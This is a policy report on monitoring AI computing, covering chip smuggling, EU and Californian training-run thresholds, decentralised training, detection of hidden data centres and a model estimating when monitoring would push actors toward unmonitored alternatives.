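Export bans, rather than monitoring, explain nearly all of the chip smuggling. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before the export controls, so Chinese companies were evidently willing to buy from an American seller that knew who they were. They turned to smugglers after the United States banned the sales, and by 2024 some were paying far above the normal price.

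The same is true of renting. Alibaba went to Singapore because it wanted computing on chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. It wasn't trying to escape notice, or at least made little effort to, since Apex's registered address is in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary. Megaspeed changed owners three weeks after the ban on selling to Chinese-headquartered companies, so if the change was a response to American policy, it was a response to being denied chips rather than to being monitored.

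What happened to Megaspeed in June 2025 comes closest to a case of monitoring pushing a company toward unmonitored alternatives. If Jensen Huang's account is right, the company disliked having its equipment inspected and later got chips from suppliers other than Nvidia. But it changed suppliers because the monitoring had led Nvidia to stop selling to it. The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed, so officials probably did not lose track of it.

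For most of this period, monitoring was weak. Exporters could ship billions of dollars of chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was, on paper, a Singaporean company, so officials had no applications to examine. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all American export controls. The Commerce Department credits its "proactive monitoring" with identifying Megaspeed in 2024, but by then the company had been a certified Nvidia provider for at least a month and possibly a year.

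Chip smuggling and renting computing abroad provide only limited evidence about whether monitoring backfires, because hardly anyone was watching these buyers closely. Their behaviour shows that Chinese developers will go to great trouble and expense to get chips they have been refused, but not how a lawful customer in Jakarta or São Paulo would react to being monitored.

The remote-access rule could now make Chinese developers harder to see, though again by denying them access to chips. A company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia may turn to Huawei's chips or smuggled ones inside China, where American officials can't ask an operator for its records. Some will do less training, because Huawei has few chips to spare and smuggled ones are expensive. Others may get a licence and become more visible. How many operators have applied for licences by the February deadline, and how many have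 ended their Chinese contracts, should give the first indication of which response is most common.

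## Reporting thresholds, decentralised training and hidden data centres

Laws that make developers report large training runs exempt small ones, because regulators don't want paperwork from every student who trains a model. The limit in the remote-access rule does the same for rented chips. But when a limit is published, developers know how large a run they can carry out without reporting it.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that know-your-customer rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing would show anyone who wanted to avoid them exactly how to do so. The essay compared attempts to control AI development to the War on Drugs and predicted that they would drive much of that development "into the dark".

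But without a reporting law, developers don't have to report runs of any size, so a threshold doesn't by itself hide the runs below it. When a developer shrinks its run to stay under the threshold, overseers lose information only if they could already see its runs some other way, for example because it published the details. Many developers used to publish the size of their models and training data. OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety, when neither Europe nor California had a threshold in law.

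### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Amendments passed this year postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review.

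California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that exceeds it must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law doesn't require developers to announce that a training run has begun. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with similar aims, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

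Both laws count later training, such as fine-tuning, towards the total, so a developer that splits a run into parts must still report it if the parts together exceed the threshold. The European duties apply to any model offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, so moving the computers abroad doesn't remove them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

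### Do developers stay below the lines?

There is no public evidence that any developer has kept a model below either threshold, delayed one or moved its business to avoid reporting. OpenAI warned in 2024 that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed that bill, so the prediction was never tested. SB 53 requires much less, and no large developer has said that it is leaving because of it.

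Meta came closest to withholding a model. In July 2024 it said it would not release a forthcoming model in the EU that handled both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training. That same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although training it had taken almost four times the computation set by the European threshold.

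The incentives suggest that leading developers wouldn't find it worthwhile to shrink a run. Suppose that a company plans to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP and halves this to stay below the European line. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate the company would need about eight months of progress to make up for the missing half:

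log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years

Avoidance seems most likely among companies that are already two years behind, since they might not mind a smaller model. A company competing for first place would lose far more from an eight-month delay than from filing a report.

Economists detect tax avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a tax threshold. Researchers could do the same for AI models, but most large developers no longer publish their training compute, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A modest cluster of models just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

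A model below the reporting threshold is not necessarily hidden. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, is training a model with 535 billion parameters and publishing its code, experiments and training logs as it goes, although no law requires it to report the run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 18 trillion tokens of data and 23 billion parameters active at a time, which works out at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold.

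Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023. Raising the threshold would spare smaller companies the paperwork, but it would also let larger training runs go unmonitored. Models below any fixed threshold become more capable every year, even if nobody tries to avoid reporting. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 10^24 FLOP in two years.

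### What banks learned about splitting

For more than 50 years, banks in the United States have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers respond by making several smaller deposits. This is called structuring, which means dividing an activity into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold. Congress made structuring cash transactions a crime in 1986, even when the money is lawful. Banks must add up each customer's cash transactions in a day, and must report suspicious patterns even if no single transaction reaches the threshold.

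Some people with lawful money will split their deposits to avoid a report when doing so takes almost no effort or money. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed cases of this practice, known as structuring, in which the tax agency had seized money. Where auditors could establish the source of the money, it was legal in 91 per cent of cases. The agency had chosen which cases to pursue, so the figure doesn't describe structuring in general.

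A bank also counts the cash it receives, whereas usually only the developer counts a training run's total compute. Splitting a run takes more skill than splitting a deposit, but some ways of doing it might add little to the cost. There is no known case so far of a developer splitting a run to avoid reporting, and AI regulation has no equivalent of the American law that makes it an offence to split deposits for that purpose.

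### Detecting a split training run

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect structuring with information they mostly collect already. Their argument has five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run training at the frontier, meaning the scale of the most advanced models.
2. Those companies can record how much computing and network capacity each job uses without reading the customer's code or data.
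3. They know who their customers are.
4. They can share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
5. Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

Cloud companies would first flag every job that might be training and exceeds a threshold well below the legal one. If the legal threshold were 10^26 FLOP, for example, they could flag jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more. Someone would then add up each customer's flagged jobs over time and across providers, and send an inspector if the total was too high. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this would produce false alarms, but think a few extra inspections are acceptable. They don't expect to make evasion impossible, but would be satisfied if it took three years or more, because the resulting model would be out of date.

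They considered the possible forms of structuring and concluded that the method would catch all but one, in which the parts of a model could train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. They found no demonstration of such training near frontier scale. They reached their conclusion by reasoning, since they had no split runs to test the method on.

The assumption about sharing looks weakest. Seferis and Fist say that companies have only partly put sharing into practice, and that governments in the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. The assumption about numbers is also weaker than it seems. Perhaps ten companies can host a frontier run, but many more can host a job of 10^24 FLOP, which needs about 290 H100s for 100 days, so the duty to report would have to cover many neocloud companies. Developers that train in their own data centres would need a separate arrangement.

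*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises a further difficulty, because the scheme works only if each cloud company can tell training from other work on its own machines. If customers could reliably disguise training, there would be nothing to add up. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that they could. The step in which a model learns takes about twice as many operations as the step in which it produces an answer, and the extra operations use energy.

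In June 2025, RAND, an American research institute, published a study of cloud providers based on game theory, which analyses situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others do. According to Ansari, the study found that know-your-customer checks depend on access to specialised measurements that reveal a user's identity and intentions, not on a compute threshold. Its measure for recognising AI work is the proportion of a chip's instructions that combine multiplication with addition, the basic operation of AI models. This matters for structuring because a provider that checks every customer doesn't lose track of one whose jobs are small. However, the provider also has to check many more lawful customers, which gives each of them a little more reason to go elsewhere.

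Ansari also describes an intermediate option from Egan and Heim, in which providers track each customer's total chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. Any one company could do this easily, but coordination between companies is again difficult.

### Why training usually happens in one place

When chips train a model together, each processes some of the data and calculates how the parameters should change, and the chips must combine these changes before the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they exchange updates several times a second, so developers put the chips in one building and connect them with special high-speed cables. Distance adds delay, partly because light travels through optical fibre at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

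Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for exchanging every update while training a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed, exchanging a single update would take about eight days. Training needed around 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

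Newer methods loosen this limit by having each site work alone for longer and send less data each time it communicates. Researchers have cut communication by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same result, and that 10,000 might need six times as much.

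*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a training run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many owners contribute computers over the internet and nobody has central control. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across more than one data centre. Distributed training barely affects monitoring, because a regulator still has a single company to ask.

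### The largest decentralised runs

Decentralised runs are much smaller. The compute figures below apply the six-times rule from the start of the report.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
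| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, tested three of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, about the same as guessing among four answers. Covenant-72B did a little worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, but it had trained on roughly half as much data. Decentralised training in 2026 could thus produce a model that was respectable by 2023 standards.

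Pluralis-8B is small, but it was trained on more unusual hardware. *Agora* (2026), the paper describing it, reports that 330 contributors, most with consumer graphics cards, joined and left over 40 days, and that none of them ever held the complete model. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional run on H100s.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than those for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, mainly because decentralised projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

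Growth in 2026 seems to have fallen well short of that trend. A twentyfold increase on the largest run of late 2025 would have reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by now. The largest run since then was Covenant-72B, which used about a twentieth of that compute and was already under way when Epoch AI made its projection. If frontier runs grew another fivefold in the meantime, the gap has widened to roughly 5,000 times. The gap isn't closing at the moment, but one year is a short period in which to judge a trend made up of a few large projects, and somebody may be preparing a bigger run.

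The peak capacity of Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, gives one indication of how large a decentralised training run could become. It was enough to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold and a fifth of California's. Kryś and colleagues warn that this raw capacity doesn't translate directly into AI training, which is a very different kind of work. Epoch AI gives a higher estimate of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming a network worth $30 billion, like Bitcoin's. However, Bitcoin pays its miners, and no decentralised AI project has yet found a way to pay contributors on that scale.

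Even the companies that promote decentralised training don't always use it. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, ran the larger INTELLECT-3 project in a conventional cluster.

### Why people build them

These projects most often cite cost as their reason. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that only the largest technology companies can afford to train big models from scratch. Lidin and colleagues hope to lower the cost and let more people take part, and *Agora* proposes using the many privately owned chips that sit idle. Some of the motivation is ideological. Kryś and colleagues say the movement wants collectively owned models as a counterweight to a handful of very large companies. Investors had put about $145 million into the leading start-ups by 2025.

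Governments and large companies have practical reasons of their own to link distant data centres. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) recommends distributed training as public policy, so that European countries can combine data centres that are too small individually. Large American companies want to avoid having to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Hyperdimensional adds that American export controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to get more out of the chips they have, which would be a response to being denied chips.

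None of these works gives avoiding oversight as an aim, but a group with that aim would have good reason not to say so. The projects' openness is better evidence that they weren't trying to avoid oversight. Covenant-72B's organisers coordinated contributors through a public blockchain and released the model at several stages of training, while Pluralis published a live dashboard. A regulator could learn more online about either run than about most commercial models. The projects might still make monitoring harder in future, since a later developer with worse motives could use the same methods in private.

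### Concerns and benefits

Kryś and colleagues worry most about four consequences:

- Dangerous capabilities could spread to more people, especially if companies that now publish their models stop doing so and decentralised groups take their place.
- Regulators would find training harder to detect if it no longer needed one large, conspicuous cluster.
- Methods that need little communication make structuring more feasible, although Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.
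- If a network had no central operator, nobody could order it to stop training or running a dangerous model.

The last of these concerned a stated goal of the movement, since no project had become fully decentralised when they wrote. They also criticised governments and cloud companies for moving too slowly on customer checks and on ways to recognise training.

Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. It could reduce the power of a few companies over a technology that everyone may come to depend on. It could also make use of private data, such as medical or vehicle records, without the owner handing it over, and countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their citizens' data at home. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to prepare its defences, they think governments may not need to intervene. They expect the largest companies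 to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any improvement in the methods and still have far more chips. Export controls would therefore remain useful.

Reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, could weaken that reassurance. In this method, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which different computers can make separately. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributors' machines to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters this way. Kryś and colleagues note that the resulting model seemed to perform worse than the original, though the decentralised method may not have been the cause.

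*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could use distributed training to escape rules written for large data centres. It recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection.

### What gives a hidden data centre away

A developer could instead build a data centre secretly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to find unauthorised training or data centres. Half of them, including satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records, need little or no help from the suspected country. Whether they work depends heavily on the size of the site.

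Electricity use is the hardest part of a large data centre to conceal. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A site on that scale needs its own substations and an agreement with a power company. But the 10,000-chip cluster described at the start of the report, which could train a model close to the European threshold in under a month, needs only about 14 megawatts, less than many factories use. Ansari cautions that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

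A power meter at a known site can show more. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Of the eight ways of hiding training they tested, only one worked against short observations, and a full day of measurements still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs hidden that way. In small experiments, hiding training that way took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. The detection rates come from simulations, and somebody must first know that the site exists and be allowed to install a meter.

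Satellite images can show that a large building is going up, but they may not establish whether it is for AI work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that most large data centres contain ordinary computers. If the chips were split among smaller buildings, those buildings would need a great deal of optical fibre between them, and the construction would be easy to notice, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer. They estimate that only about a dozen companies own enough capacity for a frontier model, even when all of a company's sites are counted together.

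Purchases can also reveal a data centre, since 10,000 H100s cost about $250 million, but this is less reliable when chips are smuggled. American officials mostly don't know where the chips smuggled into China are, although the Chinese government may well know, so a data centre hidden from one government can be known to another.

People are a less predictable source of evidence. A frontier developer employs hundreds or thousands of staff, any of whom might talk, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. A smaller project needs far fewer people, so there are fewer who might talk. The report on Covenant-72B, for example, has nine authors.

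A private company would therefore have almost no chance of hiding a frontier data centre for long, and would gain little by trying, since neither the European nor the Californian law forbids training. A smaller site capable of 10^25 FLOP, however, could easily pass for an ordinary data centre. Governments are the most likely to build a large one in secret, because they control the power companies, the planning records and the land, but even they don't always succeed. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Fordow, and Western governments exposed it in 2009, before it began operating.

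### Open-weight models

Someone who wants a capable model without being monitored can usually download an open-weight model instead of training one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly seven times as much as training Covenant-72B. Downloading it takes hours and costs almost nothing. Joining a decentralised run or building a secret data centre seems to take much more effort and produce a worse model.

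Modifying such a model seldom triggers a report either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Seferis and Fist cite research that found it easy and cheap to remove a model's safety training, and they list open-weight models as a case their detection method doesn't cover. They regard this mainly as a future problem because they think today's open models aren't dangerous enough for it to matter. If dangerous abilities appeared only in models trained with 100 times more compute, starting from an existing model would save very little of that compute.

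That reasoning becomes less reassuring as costs fall. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how a capability spreads after a developer first demonstrates it. Better hardware and methods make the capability cheaper to reproduce, so more people find it worth acquiring. Controls can delay this spread but can't stop it indefinitely.

Meta and DeepSeek published their open models for commercial and strategic reasons, and would presumably have done so without government monitoring of training runs. When a developer switches to an open model, overseers can still test the model it downloaded, but they don't learn who is using it or for what purpose. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP and it is available in Europe, its original developer must report it to the European Commission.

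Monitoring chips can still reveal some activity. Kryś and colleagues note that running a powerful model for many users at once takes specialised hardware, usually in large clusters, so a cloud company may notice a customer even if that customer never trained a model. But a customer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that dangerous use of this kind would probably not stand out from ordinary heavy use in a cloud provider's records.

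## Estimating when monitoring of AI computing would backfire

Someone who only needs a finished model can avoid oversight with almost no effort by downloading one, whereas a company that trains frontier models would have to give up much of its computing to escape notice. Estimates of backfire therefore have to treat these actors separately. The histories of drug precursors, encryption and cryptocurrency can inform these estimates, although each differs from AI in important ways.

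### The three histories beside AI

| | Drug precursors | Encryption | Cryptocurrency | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest substitute | Other chemicals or imported drugs, eventually as good | Free or foreign software, about as good | Another exchange or mixer, nearly identical | For training, Huawei's chips, slower and scarce; for use, open-weight models |
| Time to adapt | Four months to two years for methamphetamine | A few years | Days for exchange users, months for miners | Probably years for frontier training, hours for a download |
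| Physical visibility | Low for hidden laboratories | None | Payments public but owners hidden; large mines draw a lot of power | High for large sites, low for small ones |
| Concentration of supply | High for some inputs in 1995, lower later | Very low | High for exchanges, low for software | Very high for chips, low for copies of models |
| Watching or denial | Both together | Mostly denial | Mostly denial, plus identity checks at exchanges | Denial for China, more and more watching elsewhere |

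The precursor cases probably exaggerate how readily most AI companies would move to unmonitored alternatives. Methamphetamine producers were already breaking the law and had little more to lose by switching chemicals, while a neocloud has a legal business to protect. But the cases also exaggerate how quickly restrictions on chips would take effect. Drug producers use up their chemicals and have to keep buying more, which is why the 1995 disruption took effect so fast. Smuggled chips keep working for years, so developers in China would still have a large stock if smuggling stopped tomorrow.

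Past controls on encryption are a good guide to what would happen with open-weight models, but a poor one for frontier training. Two programmers in Australia could write a free substitute for American encryption software, but nobody can write a substitute for an H100 chip. TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. Model weights are much easier to get because they can be copied. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1 terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy over a 100-megabit connection. Barnett adds that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Chip monitoring can therefore cover training fairly well and still miss many of the places where models are run.

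Cryptocurrency users can change services in minutes, but an AI developer has to move its data, adapt its software and find a supplier with spare chips, so it is much less likely to leave over a small annoyance. If it did leave, though, no public blockchain would show where it went.

The histories also share a bias because they mostly concern people who were refused something. Those people have a stronger reason to look elsewhere than people who only have to identify themselves, so the estimates below rely less on the histories than on the evidence from AI itself.

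### Inputs for four kinds of actor

In the formula given earlier, q0 is the chance that overseers see a piece of activity before the rule. After the rule, q1 is that chance for actors who stay and q2 for actors who move, and r is the fraction of the movers' activity that survives. Backfire requires the risk-weighted share that moves, s, to satisfy:

s > (q1 − q0) ÷ [r(1 − q2) − (1 − q1)]

A quick test is to suppose that everyone moved. The unseen part would then be r(1 − q2), and movement can cause backfire only if that is more than 1 − q0, the part unseen before the rule.

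Computing is "seen" if American or allied officials know who controls it and roughly how much there is. The rule combines location checks on exported chips, customer checks by cloud companies and reports on large training runs. All the inputs are judgements, though evidence constrains some of them. Their ranges are in brackets.

| Actor | q0 | q1 | q2 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 0.75 (0.6–0.8) | 0.9 (0.85–0.95) | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 0.7 (0.4–0.9) |
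| Foreign buyers of American chips | 0.4 (0.3–0.6) | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 0.6 (0.4–0.9) |
| Firms denied those chips | 0.25 (0.1–0.4) | 0.5 (0.45–0.7) | 0.1 (0.05–0.3) | 0.6 (0.4–0.8) |
| Small or decentralised groups | 0.3 (0.2–0.35) | 0.45 (0.4–0.6) | 0.15 (0.05–0.3) | 0.9 (0.8–1) |

Large developers are already easy to see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Using power disclosures, financial filings and its own study of data centres, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, give or take about 30 per cent. Officials with legal powers should be able to estimate the total more accurately, although they would learn less about what each chip was doing. A developer that went abroad would still need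 sites too large to hide, but the host government might not share what it knew, so q2 is set at 0.5. The developer would also struggle to find enough computing capacity, because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large GPU clusters, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The share of developers likely to move is put at under 2 per cent, since no large developer has left California over its reporting law.

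For foreign cloud companies and governments, the evidence on q0 conflicts. CNAS found in 2024 that nobody could reliably say who had exported chips. But according to figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued hardware equivalent to about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 GPUs the company had imported, or 63 per cent. Megaspeed was under suspicion by then and probably got more attention than most, so 0.6 is the top of the range. A location check would raise the figure substantially, but it can't identify remote users, which keeps q1 well below 1. The value of r reflects Huawei's slower chips, their limited supply and the legal risk of using them.

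Few of these buyers seem likely to leave now. G42 and Humain accepted conditions much stricter than a location check. Malaysia is the best candidate for a counterexample. In September it was seriously evaluating Huawei's hardware for a $494 million state project, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The project's stated purpose is greater control over national data. Distrust of American technology may well play a part, but Bloomberg's sources didn't mention chip tracking.

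Even a switch by Malaysia would be small. The project's whole budget would buy about 20,000 chips at $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, when roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold in total. Excluding China's share, everyone else had fewer than 4 million. If foreign buyers had only a quarter of those, the project would represent 2 per cent of their chips. For now, it seems reasonable to estimate that 1 to 10 per cent would move to unmonitored alternatives. That range could double by the end of the decade if Huawei has chips to spare.

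Most of the firms that are denied American chips are Chinese. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, and that about 25 per cent of the diversion had been detected. That detection rate is partly a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's range extends to 80 per cent, but the ceiling used in this section is 40 per cent because investigators often discovered the smuggling long after the chips had gone.

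Chip prices help us estimate r. Epoch AI says smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so a fixed budget would buy between half and two-thirds as many. Some firms would switch to Huawei's chips instead and might keep more of their capacity. These firms have already gone to great trouble to get computing power, so 30 to 70 per cent of their activity might move to avoid a check that would expose it. The upper limit is well below 100 per cent because Huawei's chips are scarce and some firms would accept a licensed rental if they could get one.

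Small groups are the hardest to judge. Some publish everything, as the organisers of Covenant-72B did, while others rent a few dozen chips without being asked why. Thresholds exempt most of them, so the rule raises q1 only a little. They also have excellent substitutes, including consumer graphics cards and open-weight models, which is why r is close to 1. They could move easily, but most have no reason to hide. The estimate for small groups is 10 to 30 per cent.

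### What the estimates imply

For foreign buyers, the central inputs give:

(0.75 − 0.4) ÷ [0.6 × 0.7 − 0.25] = 0.35 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 206%

In this calculation, monitoring can't backfire, because more than 100% of developers would have to move to unmonitored alternatives. The next table repeats the calculation for each actor, first with the central inputs and then with every input at the end of its range that is worst for monitoring.

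| Actor | Share that must move, central inputs | Share that must move, worst inputs | Share likely to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 60% | 10% | under 2% |
| Foreign buyers | impossible | 11% | 1–10% |
| Denied firms | impossible | 24% | 30–70% |
| Small groups | 70% | 14% | 10–30% |

With the central inputs, monitoring doesn't backfire for anyone. If 5 per cent of foreign buyers' activity moved, the unseen part would fall from 60 to 26 per cent of the original total. If a fifth of small groups' activity moved, it would fall only from 70 to 59 per cent, a gain small enough that a poorly designed rule could easily eliminate it.

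Denied firms are the most likely to move, yet backfire is impossible for them in the central case. Officials see so little of their activity now that they have little visibility to lose, and a good part of that activity would stop if the firms moved. If half of the activity moved, the unseen part would fall from 75 to 52 per cent. Much of that improvement would come from computing that stopped, though, which some people would count as a success of denial.

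Setting any one input to the worst end of its range does not lower the backfire threshold to the share likely to move. For denied firms, the threshold falls that far when two inputs are at their worst values. If officials already see 40 per cent of the activity and 80 per cent of it survives a move, only 45 per cent has to move for monitoring to backfire, which is quite plausible.

The input r is the one to watch because it will probably rise as Huawei's chips improve. If the other inputs stay at their central values, backfire among denied firms becomes possible once r passes 0.83. When r is 0.95, the threshold is 70 per cent, which is the top of the likely range, and it falls to 63 per cent if nothing is lost in the move. For foreign buyers, the threshold would still be 78 per cent even with a perfect substitute, because monitoring reveals much more about those who stay.

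The number of untracked chips can also matter more than their share. Barnett argues that enough untracked chips could undermine restraint on AI development even if governments tracked most of the world's stock. About 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in a little over three months. That many chips is less than 5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The table therefore offers little reassurance to someone worried about a single hidden project, but that person has even less reason to prefer no monitoring, since most of the smuggled chips reached China in its absence.

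### Better access in return for monitoring

The simplest way to keep buyers from switching to unmonitored chips is to reward them for accepting monitoring. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed doing this by amending the AI Diffusion Rule. In middle-tier countries where diversion was a concern, the amendment would have cut the yearly limit for small buyers from 1,700 H100s to 200, but kept the full 1,700 for chips with approved security features such as location checks. Chip makers would then compete to build features that regulators accept.

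Burga's precedent is a 2016 Commerce Department rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer and advertise storage that meets the standard. The rule worked much better than the Clipper chip, probably because customers wanted the security anyway. A tracker, by contrast, offers a buyer little apart from the access that comes with it.

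The proposal also depends on officials restricting unmonitored chips, because otherwise the reward for accepting monitoring is meaningless. A buyer who dislikes both monitoring and restrictions may go to Huawei instead. The rule that Burga wanted to amend never took effect, but the licences now required for Malaysia and four other countries could create the same incentive if officials approved tracked chips faster.

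Extending the bargain to China would be a mistake. Burga advises against it because a determined state could get around the security features. Tang and Tran add that buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and the line between civilian and military use is blurred.

### How much to collect

Supporters of location checks stress that the checks reveal little. The CAIS Action Fund points out that chip operators already track each GPU's power consumption and temperature, which is far more intrusive than tracking its rough location. Buyers who already share that data have little reason to object to location checks.

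The objection is that collecting less information also lets officials see less. Suppose a lighter check drives nobody away but lets officials see 60 per cent of foreign buyers' activity instead of 75, leaving 40 per cent unseen. With the central inputs, the fuller check would have to drive away 88 per cent of activity before it left as much unseen. If Huawei's chips were good enough for 90 per cent of the work to survive, that threshold would fall to 39 per cent. At least for now, avoiding displacement is therefore a weak reason to collect less, and protecting privacy and trade secrets is a better one.

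One compromise is to collect little information routinely and more when something looks wrong. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separates checks on a chip's location, user and use, and suggests that an odd result from a cheap location check could trigger a video or on-site inspection. Officials would learn less about most buyers than under constant inspection. Somebody would still have to check customers for forbidden remote users, and a suspicious government would want its own engineers to be able to examine the software.

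### Who runs the checks

CSET wants an independent organisation to run the servers because a chip seller has an interest in the results. Limited government capacity is another reason to use one. Avellar reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work. If nobody follows up the results, q1 stays close to q0 and monitoring annoys buyers for almost no gain.

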